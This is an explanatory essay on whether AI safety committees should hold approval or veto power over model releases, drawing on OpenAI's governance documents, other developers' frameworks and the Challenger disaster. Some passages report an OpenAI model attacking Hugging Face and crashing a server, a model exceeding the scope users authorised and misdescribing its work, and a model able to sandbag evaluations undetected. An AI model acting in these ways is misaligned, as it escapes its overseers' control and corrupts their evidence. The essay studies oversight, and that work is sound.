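# Approval rules and veto rules for releasing AI models

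## The two rules and where they give different results

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. A safety committee, usually made up of company directors, may then review a model's safety and help decide whether to release it. Under an *approval rule*, a release may go ahead only if the committee says yes, while under a *veto rule*, it goes ahead unless the committee says no.

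The two rules produce the same releases if the committee meets, has the file in time and reaches a majority. They give different results when the committee doesn't reach a decision, which can happen because the vote is tied, members have left, the review runs late or nobody told the committee about the launch. The model then can't be released under an approval rule, but it can under a veto rule.

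### How a model reaches the public

A model usually passes through four stages. The developer trains and tests it in isolated computing environments, and then employees use it for their own work. Next, a limited set of outside customers or testers may get access. The last stage is general release, when anyone can sign up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Limited access is a step within external deployment, and OpenAI's possible safeguards include gradually widening the user group while monitoring for abuse.

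So one model can involve several release decisions, and a rule about "release" has to name the steps it governs. The early steps matter too. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI then paused some of its internal workloads and delayed its largest planned training run of one kind. Those were pauses in development, whereas a *hold* is a decision, or a default, that keeps a model from being released for the time being. OpenAI's later decision to keep back its model GPT-6.1 Astra was a hold.

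The people who built a model normally propose its release, with management's support, and present evidence to the reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Capabilities Report of test results showing what the model can do. If the model has dangerous abilities, they add a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The reviewers read this material and may ask for more. Most of the testing happens inside the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*), so reviewers largely depend on evidence that the proposer's own organisation produced.

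The reviewers check the evidence against a *safety framework*, the developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training continues or release follows. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level (one that could, for instance, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon) needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These frameworks change often. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework by August 2026.

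A framework of this kind can describe the tests in great detail and still not say what happens when the reviewers give no answer. Tightening the test thresholds would not settle this, but a company could do so in one sentence without changing any threshold.

A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board of a company, or of the nonprofit that controls it, has delegated a subject. Such committees may become common. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, each company is expected to designate an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee is to oversee the company's safety controls, receive reports from internal teams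 and outside auditors, and make sure the problems they find are fixed. A committee could carry out these supervisory duties under an approval rule, under a veto rule, or with no say over any launch.

### What each rule does when the committee does not answer

When the developer wants to release a model, the committee may have said yes, said no, or given no answer. An approval rule permits release only if the committee has said yes. A veto rule permits release unless the committee has said no. The rules therefore give different results only when the committee has given no answer, which can happen in several ways.

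| What happens in the committee | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| It votes yes | Release | Release |
| It votes no | Hold | Hold |
| It ties | Hold | Release |
| It lacks a quorum | Hold | Release |
| It runs out of time | Hold | Release |
| It asks for more data | Hold until it has the data and votes yes | Release when the time for objecting ends, unless the request stops the clock |
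| Nobody tells it about the release | Hold; a launch would break the rule | Release, unless the rule makes notice a condition |

The two rules give the same result in the top two rows. In the other five, the committee reaches no decision, so the rule determines the outcome. The *default outcome* is what happens to the release if the safety body reaches no decision, and choosing between an approval rule and a veto rule means choosing that default.

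The difference between the two rules is clearest in a tied vote. Suppose four directors are split two against two on whether to release a model, and a motion needs a majority to pass. Under an approval rule, they vote on a motion to approve the release. It fails, so the model isn't released. Under a veto rule, they vote on a motion to object to the release. That motion also fails, so the model is released, even though every director holds the same opinion as before.

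Requests for more data are a normal part of safety reviews. Under OpenAI's framework, the internal group that reviews safeguards can recommend deployment, find the safeguards insufficient, or ask for further evaluation. A reviewer who asks for further evaluation has not yet decided whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under an approval rule, the developer has to delay the release until she decides. Under a veto rule, she has a deadline, and if the data arrive late, she must either object on incomplete evidence or let the release go ahead.

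The "hold" in the bottom row depends on how a developer defines the releases that need review and who applies that definition, which neither rule settles. Developers put out small updates all the time, and no committee could look at each one. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, significant changes to the conditions of an existing deployment (such as publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that others can run it), and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The internal review group decides whether a model is covered in doubtful cases, but only if someone raises the doubt. If a product team sincerely believes that its update is minor, the update goes out without review under either rule.

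### Three things that are not the default

How strict a rule is depends on both its default and the number of votes needed, though people often call approval rules strict and veto rules lax based on the default alone. Suppose a committee of five directors votes four to one to release a model. An approval rule that requires three yes votes allows the release, but a veto rule that lets any single director object blocks it. When everyone is present and the committee is divided, this veto rule is much stricter than the approval rule.

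When every member votes, the two rules can be made equivalent by choosing the right thresholds. If a committee has *n* members and approval takes *k* yes votes, a veto rule that takes *n* − *k* + 1 no votes always gives the same result. For example, if approval takes three yes votes from four directors, the equivalent veto takes two no votes, and a tie means a hold under both rules. The results can differ when members are absent. Suppose two of five directors are away and the other three vote two to one in favour. An approval rule that needs three yes votes holds the model, while a veto rule that needs three no votes releases it. Lower thresholds reduce this difference but don't remove it. If nobody votes, the model is held even if approval needs only one yes vote, and released even if a veto needs only one no vote.

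The standard of evidence, which sets how sure a member must be before voting a given way, is another separate matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a cautious example, in which the company has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A committee could adopt that standard under either rule. Its members would then vote against release more often, or attach more conditions to a yes vote. But the standard has an effect only when members examine the evidence and vote. Under a veto rule, a model that the committee has not examined can be released however demanding the standard is.

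If a committee's answer is not binding, the committee works under neither rule. OpenAI's internal review group, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and under the April 2025 framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". For a group like this, every row of the table would have the entry "the chief executive decides", including the row in which the group votes no. Its advice may carry a great deal of weight in practice, and a chief executive who overrides a written warning takes a risk, but the outcome does not depend on whether the group answers.

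Ordinary usage blurs the difference between approval and veto. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) calls the board's power over leadership's deployment decisions a "veto". Under the 2025 framework, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is wider than a veto, because the board could also turn a hold into a release. The word "approve" can also mislead unless it is clear what is being approved. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports, but that power does not extend to approving models.

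### Two rules with misleading names

Labels are unreliable, but a company's rule can be identified by what happens if the committee receives the file and never acts. If the model is eventually released anyway, the company has a veto rule; otherwise, it has an approval rule.

A company's policy might give its safety committee a "veto" but set no deadline for objecting and require each release to wait until the committee finishes its review. If the committee does nothing, the release keeps waiting. Only the committee can end the wait, and a statement that it has finished and does not object amounts to approval. The policy is in effect an approval rule, and the committee can block a release as effectively by delaying its review as by objecting.

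This result depends on the provision that the release waits for the committee. Without it, a veto with no deadline is weak, because the committee has to object before the launch, and the developer under review chooses the launch date. Drafters can easily leave open whether the release must wait. For example, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives a board committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, but it states no deadline and does not specify whether a launch must wait while the committee deliberates.

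A company's policy might forbid release without the committee's "approval" but treat approval as given 30 days after the committee receives the file. If the committee does nothing, the model is released on day 31, so this is a veto rule with a 30-day deadline. For the first 30 days, an observer could not tell it from an approval rule, because the model stays unreleased under both. On paper, it may even look like the more careful of the two policies because it contains the word "approval".

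Small amendments can make the second policy work like an approval rule. Suppose a request for more data stops the 30-day clock, and the committee may make as many requests as it likes. The committee can then block a release indefinitely by sending a request once a month, without ever voting no. The policy is still a veto rule by the strict test, because a committee that does nothing can no longer block the release from day 31. A cap on the number of requests, or on the total time they can add, would restore the original effect.

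Anyone drafting a rule for releasing models has to answer the following questions, or somebody will have to improvise any missing answers close to a launch.

- Default: if the committee gives no answer, does the model go out or stay in?
- Clock: how long does the committee have, what event starts the time running, and does a request for data stop it?
- Tie: what counts as a decision when members split evenly, or when too few of them can vote?
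- Emergency: may anyone act without the normal review, in which defined cases, and does that power cover urgent releases as well as urgent holds?
- Appeal: who may take the committee's answer, or its silence, to the full board, and does the model stay in while the board considers it?
- Second key: is the committee's yes enough, or must the chief executive also agree before the model goes out?

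## What AI developers' own release rules say

OpenAI has described its safety committee's role in releases several times since 2024, sometimes as a power to veto them and sometimes as a power to approve them. It has not published the contract that would show which applies to a launch. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides whether to release a model.

### What OpenAI has promised

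OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board. In September 2024, after the committee had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards, the board made it an independent oversight committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee can delay a release "along with the full board", but it is unclear whether it can do so alone. This power amounts to a veto, because the committee's inaction does not delay a release. The announcement also gave the committee a separate power to approve the single safety framework, with criteria for launches, that OpenAI was writing.

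Wording about approving the company's actions came a year later. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they oversee charities. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. California's list is in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit (California Attorney General, 2025), and two of the memorandum's paragraphs concern releases.

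In paragraph 9, OpenAI promises that a contract between the nonprofit and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Paragraph 11 covers the committee's authority to require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can use this authority even when a model's risk is below the thresholds that would normally block a release.

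Suppose the company sends the committee the file on a new model and the committee never answers. Under paragraph 9, the company must hold the model because it has no approval, but under paragraph 11 it can release it because nobody has ordered a halt. The outcome depends on how much paragraph 9 covers.

On a broad reading, OpenAI's rule for launches is an approval rule. Every launch is a safety and security action that needs the committee's approval, and paragraph 11 confirms that the committee may refuse a model that has passed every test. On a narrow reading, the committee's formal remit, which is to oversee and review "safety and security processes and practices", limits its approval right. The committee would approve a process, such as a new safety framework, and a launch that followed the process would need no separate approval. The rule for launches would then be a veto rule, because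 a launch would go ahead unless the committee halted it under paragraph 11.

The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The practice OpenAI had announced in 2024 was for the committee to approve the framework and delay individual launches where necessary, which fits the narrow reading. The phrase would favour the broad reading if the committee was in fact already signing off each launch. The word "effective" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the approval right has to work in practice, or that the committee's powers amount to an approval right without formally being one.

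The contract should settle the question, but the public has not seen it. OpenAI must give it, and any material amendment, to the California attorney general. OpenAI also has not released the document of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, want both texts published. They point out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell what the committee has a right to approve.

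The Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a "critical decision maker" and lists its power to halt releases, which is a veto, but does not mention a right to approve them. Not For Private Gain cites Delaware's formal statement for both powers, so the approval right may have been left out only because the press release is short.

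The California memorandum makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Disputes under it go to a San Francisco court. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. But the memorandum sets no deadline for the committee's review, no quorum and no procedure for a tied vote.

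### Who decides under OpenAI's internal policies

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 predates the memorandum and leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by the board's committee. A launch can therefore go ahead once leadership approves it, unless the committee or the board intervenes, which is closer to a veto rule. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since the restructuring, so it did not reflect the committee's agreed power to halt releases. An employee checking whether a launch needed the committee's approval could find different answers in the framework and paragraph 9.

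In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older Preparedness Framework, objecting that it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The omission matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the two frameworks together describe its practices. These accounts can both be true, since OpenAI may follow the fuller procedure in the older framework internally while only the newer one exposes it to penalties.

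OpenAI's most recent description, dated 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before each new stage. This is approval wording, because a model can't advance without a review. But the committee's part in the review is uncertain. OpenAI writes that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group "and overseen by" the committee. "May" seems to apply to both bodies, in which case a model could advance without either looking at it. OpenAI might only mean that staff handle routine cases and refer harder ones upward, but even then the committee isn't guaranteed to see any particular model.

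OpenAI is considering a similar condition for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI presents this requirement as an aim and is working on a framework to put it into practice. It would be an approval rule only if someone had to accept the documents, not if it were enough for staff to write them.

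### How the committee has used its power

The most direct evidence is testimony from Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee. He testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review also delayed the model. Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

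The delays caused by data requests are more informative about the default than the two formal delays. Under a veto rule, a request for data need not delay a launch. At OpenAI such requests did, and Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that launches normally wait for one. This is what one would expect under an approval rule, but managers at a company with a veto rule could also choose to wait for the committee. Since nobody pushed back, the testimony does not show what would happen if the company wanted to launch before the committee had finished.

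Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee in a case that OpenAI was defending. Not For Private Gain notes that there is little public information about when or why the committee used its powers, so it is hard to tell whether the delays prevented a dangerous release or gave staff another week to finish their tests.

The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is even less clear. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could extend to the tests that led to the attack. Not For Private Gain use OpenAI's own account to trace several decisions made before the attack. On 27 June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, shortly before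 the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. If nobody consulted the committee before the tests resumed, then either its approval right does not cover such decisions or the company failed to respect that right.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two decisions in September 2026 could have shown how the committee's power works. The first was the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit new vulnerabilities in a range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI began rolling it out within days.

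The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to follow TechCrunch's reporting. If so, the committee must have allowed Astra's release. But the article describes no vote, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee voted to approve the release or decided not to object. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach.

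If the committee did vote on Astra, it had little written policy to apply. The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra Critical before making that update. OpenAI had listed measures for the model, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain considers these improvised, although it credits OpenAI for announcing in August that it would revise the framework. Under an approval rule, a committee in this position could have withheld approval until the standard existed, whereas a committee with only a veto would have had to object to a launch without a written standard defining what was missing.

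In the second decision, announced on 28 September, OpenAI instead held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that researchers at the company had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model had trouble staying within the scope of what users had authorised, and there were problems with how it described its work to them. Jain also described a trade-off: a model has to keep going when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

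The Associated Press and CBS News attribute the decision to the company, and neither mentions the committee. In its November post, OpenAI writes that "we" held the model back. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection is to the lack of outside control, so it would apply even if the committee had cast the deciding vote.

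Most likely, the committee never made a decision on the model because management dropped the launch after safety staff reported bad results. Approval rules and veto rules both permit this, since neither requires a company to release anything. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back a model on the advice of their own researchers, but it shows little about what the committee could do if management disagreed with it. The committee may have signalled privately that it would block the release, but there is no public evidence that it did.

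### The committee's members and staff

When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it named four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined in September 2026. Kolter was still chair then, so the committee has five members if the other three from 2024 have stayed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment from November 2026, counts eleven directors on the nonprofit's board, all of whom except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board.

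In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has so far given outsiders little to verify.

Not For Private Gain's main criticism of the committee's capacity is that the committee lacks staff. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations but still had no chief executive. The group wrote its report, published in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. He adds expertise as a director, but his appointment does not give the committee any staff.

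OpenAI does not appear to have answered the charge directly. The closest thing to a reply is earlier testimony in *Musk v. Altman* by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This division of labour is defensible, since the committee doesn't need to repeat every test, and under the 2024 arrangements it receives regular technical reports and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. But those teams work for the company whose launches the committee reviews. An independent analyst could tell the directors which results to distrust and point out questions that nobody had asked.

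The nonprofit can get such help from the company. In paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company promised the California Attorney General that it would supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's board is partly responsible.

If a committee's approval were required for release, having too few staff would delay launches, which would soon give the company a reason to provide more. If the committee had only a veto, models it had no time to examine would be released, and the company would not have that reason to add staff.

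### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers give the decision to different people. Anthropic, for instance, requires two signatories. The classifications of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI below are based on the frameworks they published in 2025, which the companies can change at any time.

Google DeepMind has the clearest approval wording of the three. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Before a model that has reached one of these levels becomes generally available, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. If the body reaches no finding, the model cannot become generally available. The rule applies only to models that have reached one of the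 levels, so whether a launch needs approval depends on the earlier decision about whether the model has reached one.

The governance body is part of Google, and company policy requires its consent. Google DeepMind's public commitments also have a weaker legal footing than those of some rivals. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the stated missions of three developers. It takes Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity from the company's website, and Anthropic's corresponding promise from its certificate of incorporation.

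Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also uses approval wording, but gives the decision to management. Research and product teams, with other reviewers where needed, assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release, so a model cannot be released merely because no one objects. But these leaders also answer for the company's products and revenue, so Meta's policy is an approval rule only if the leadership team counts as a safety body.

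xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 uses test results as its main control. The company sets numerical limits for some dangerous behaviours and plans to assign "risk owners" to particular risks. The framework names no committee that must approve a launch or may object to one, so it contains neither an approval rule nor a veto rule. Numerical limits avoid the tied votes and absences possible in a committee, but someone still has to choose the tests, run them and decide whether a borderline score counts as a pass. The framework does not give that job to an independent body.

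### The committee promised in the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026, whose signatories include Google, Meta and xAI, could add a board committee at companies that have none. As reported, the committee's duties are limited to oversight, with no stated right to approve or veto a release, so a company could meet the terms without changing who decides on launches. The accord is voluntary, so signatories are not legally required to set up the committee.

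OpenAI has begun to describe its work as fulfilling the accord. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo will place a team of six at the company for four months and publish two reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, but they could still give OpenAI's committee evidence from outside the company, which would partly answer the complaint about staff. Neither the accord nor the agreements, as described, give the assessors a vote on release.

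| Developer | Who decides | Rule | Stated default | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, with committee oversight, under the 2025 framework; the committee's approval right in the 2025 memorandum may also cover launches | Approval wording in paragraph 9, veto wording in paragraph 11 | None | The contract, the committee's written powers, its voting rules, and which models it delayed |
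| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | A corporate governance body | Approval, for models at a critical capability level | Hold until the body finds the safety case adequate | How the body votes and how it has ruled on particular models |
| Meta (2025 framework) | A leadership team | Approval wording, but management gives the approval | Hold, by implication | Who sits on the team and how it settles disagreements |
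| xAI (2025 framework) | No safety body named | Neither | None for a reviewer's silence | Who gives the final permission to launch |
| Signatories of the White House Accord | Each company's existing decision-maker | Neither; the board committee has oversight duties | None | Whether any company will give its committee power over releases |

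## Who has to prove what

One argument for approval rules concerns the *burden of proof*, which falls on the side that loses if nobody can prove anything. The argument is that an approval rule requires the people who want to release a model to show that it is safe, while a veto rule requires the people who want to hold it back to show that it is dangerous.

The argument has three premises, each partly true: the default favours one side, the other side must supply the evidence, and the evidence about a model is often inconclusive.

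### Doubt, silence and evidence

The default does favour one side, but it applies only when the committee gives no answer, and directors who are unsure about a model can still vote. The argument therefore also assumes that unsure directors won't support whichever motion is put to them. Suppose that two of five directors think a model is safe, one thinks it dangerous, and two can't tell from the tests. If the unsure directors support neither motion, a motion to approve the model gets two votes and a motion to veto it gets one. Where three votes are needed, both motions fail, so the model is held under an approval rule and released under a veto rule.

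The main objection is that a policy can set the burden of proof separately from the default. A veto rule could require directors to object to any model the developer has not shown to be safe. The two unsure directors would then have to vote no with the third, and the model would be held. An approval rule could require directors to approve a model unless they have evidence that it is dangerous. The model would then get four yes votes and be released.

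| Rule | Instruction to directors | Evidence inconclusive, directors vote | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve only if safety is shown | Hold | Hold |
| Approval | Approve unless danger is shown | Release | Hold |
| Veto | Object unless safety is shown | Hold | Release |
| Veto | Object only if danger is shown | Release | Release |

The objection is right about committees that vote and follow their instructions, but no instruction to directors changes the last column. The default probably also affects how directors vote, because stopping a launch under a veto rule requires an open objection, which people may be reluctant to make. If a policy doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, directors are likely to infer it from the default.

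The evidence is inconclusive more often for some models than for others. A weak model clearly fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Reassuring results may also become less reliable as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI didn't find that Astra was doing this unprompted, but a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that it is harmless.

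The premise about supplying evidence does not distinguish who needs the evidence from who has it. Because most testing happens inside the company, a director who has to prove that a model is dangerous depends on evidence from people who want to launch it. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive, and a release policy can do the same. It could require the developer to hand over all its test results while allowing the committee to object only when those results show danger.

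### The Challenger launch

The burden of proof can also shift without anyone changing the rule. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

NASA's normal procedure resembled an approval rule. According to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, each contractor first certified that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Three higher levels of NASA management then reviewed the certificates. Joe Kilminster, a vice president of the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, signed for the boosters on 9 January. Neither his certificate nor the rest of the paperwork mentioned the O-ring problem. In 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, Lawrence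 Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, had imposed a formal constraint on launches, but he had then waived it for six flights in a row.

After the certificates were submitted, the procedure was closer to a veto rule. At meetings on 27 January, managers asked participants to report any problems. Nobody reported a problem with the boosters, so preparations continued. Thiokol's written approval remained in effect, although Kilminster had signed it before anyone knew how cold the launch would be.

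That evening Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that they opposed launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the 53°F flight, soot had blown past the primary seals, and the engineers expected colder, harder rubber to seal more slowly. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so NASA's managers doubted that temperature was the cause. When someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

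Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but said he would not go against the contractor. At that point Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by withholding its consent.

Thiokol then left the call for a private discussion. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. After about half an hour, Kilminster returned to the call, described the temperature data as inconclusive and recommended launching. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

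Boisjoly testified that the engineers were expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of a normal readiness review. Lund gave a similar account: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he had recognised the reversal only several days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. There was a real risk of failure, but the engineers had too little data to estimate its probability.

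NASA's managers disputed parts of this account. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. He said he had questioned creating a new launch requirement the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches under the existing ones. Hardy considered the exchange typical of readiness reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Everyone involved was testifying after a disaster they might be blamed for, so their accounts of the pressure are hard to judge. But no one disputes that Thiokol went from refusal to consent in half an hour, without any new tests, while calling the data inconclusive. If the people who wanted to launch had carried the burden of proof, inconclusive data would have meant a delay.

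The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position on the O-rings at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The commission's explicit finding about the burden of proof concerned ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and did not blame the ice for the accident, but it wrote that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe".

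Thiokol gave the required signature, but on weaker evidence than its engineers thought necessary. Rockwell gave neither a clear yes nor a clear no, and NASA treated that as permission, so a process built on approval worked like a veto rule. If NASA had required an explicit "go" from each contractor, Rockwell's concern about the ice might have stopped the launch. That requirement would not have helped with the O-rings, because Kilminster gave explicit approval for Thiokol.

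The sociologist Diane Vaughan reads the decision differently. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find misconduct, but NASA's records showed that the agency had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. Engineers examined the damage after each flight and tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to treat the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, describes the launch as a mistake that people made by conforming to NASA's norms, without breaking any rules.

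If Vaughan is right, the burden of proof had been shifting onto objectors for years before the teleconference. Each safe return made the joint look more acceptable, so by January 1986 an objector had to overturn a settled judgement. The six waivers and Mulloy's appeal to 24 past launches support her reading. Even Boisjoly had accepted a rationale for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Her account explains less well why Boisjoly and Lund found that evening's questioning so unusual.

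The two readings call for different precautions. If pressure from NASA changed Thiokol's answer, the people who sign off on a launch need protection from those who want it to go ahead. If the standard had drifted, NASA needed to write down in advance what evidence a launch required and to treat each damaged seal as a reason to look again. An AI developer could face both problems, since managers may press for a release, and several releases without visible harm can make weak tests look adequate.

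### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

In August 2026, OpenAI treated inconclusive evidence about Astra as a reason for caution. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then tightened security and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, even though it had not shown that the model was that capable. If OpenAI had required proof of danger first, that work could have continued under the old controls.

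OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company would also not go ahead with the large training run it had delayed until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI applied the same principle to security alerts during training and testing. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

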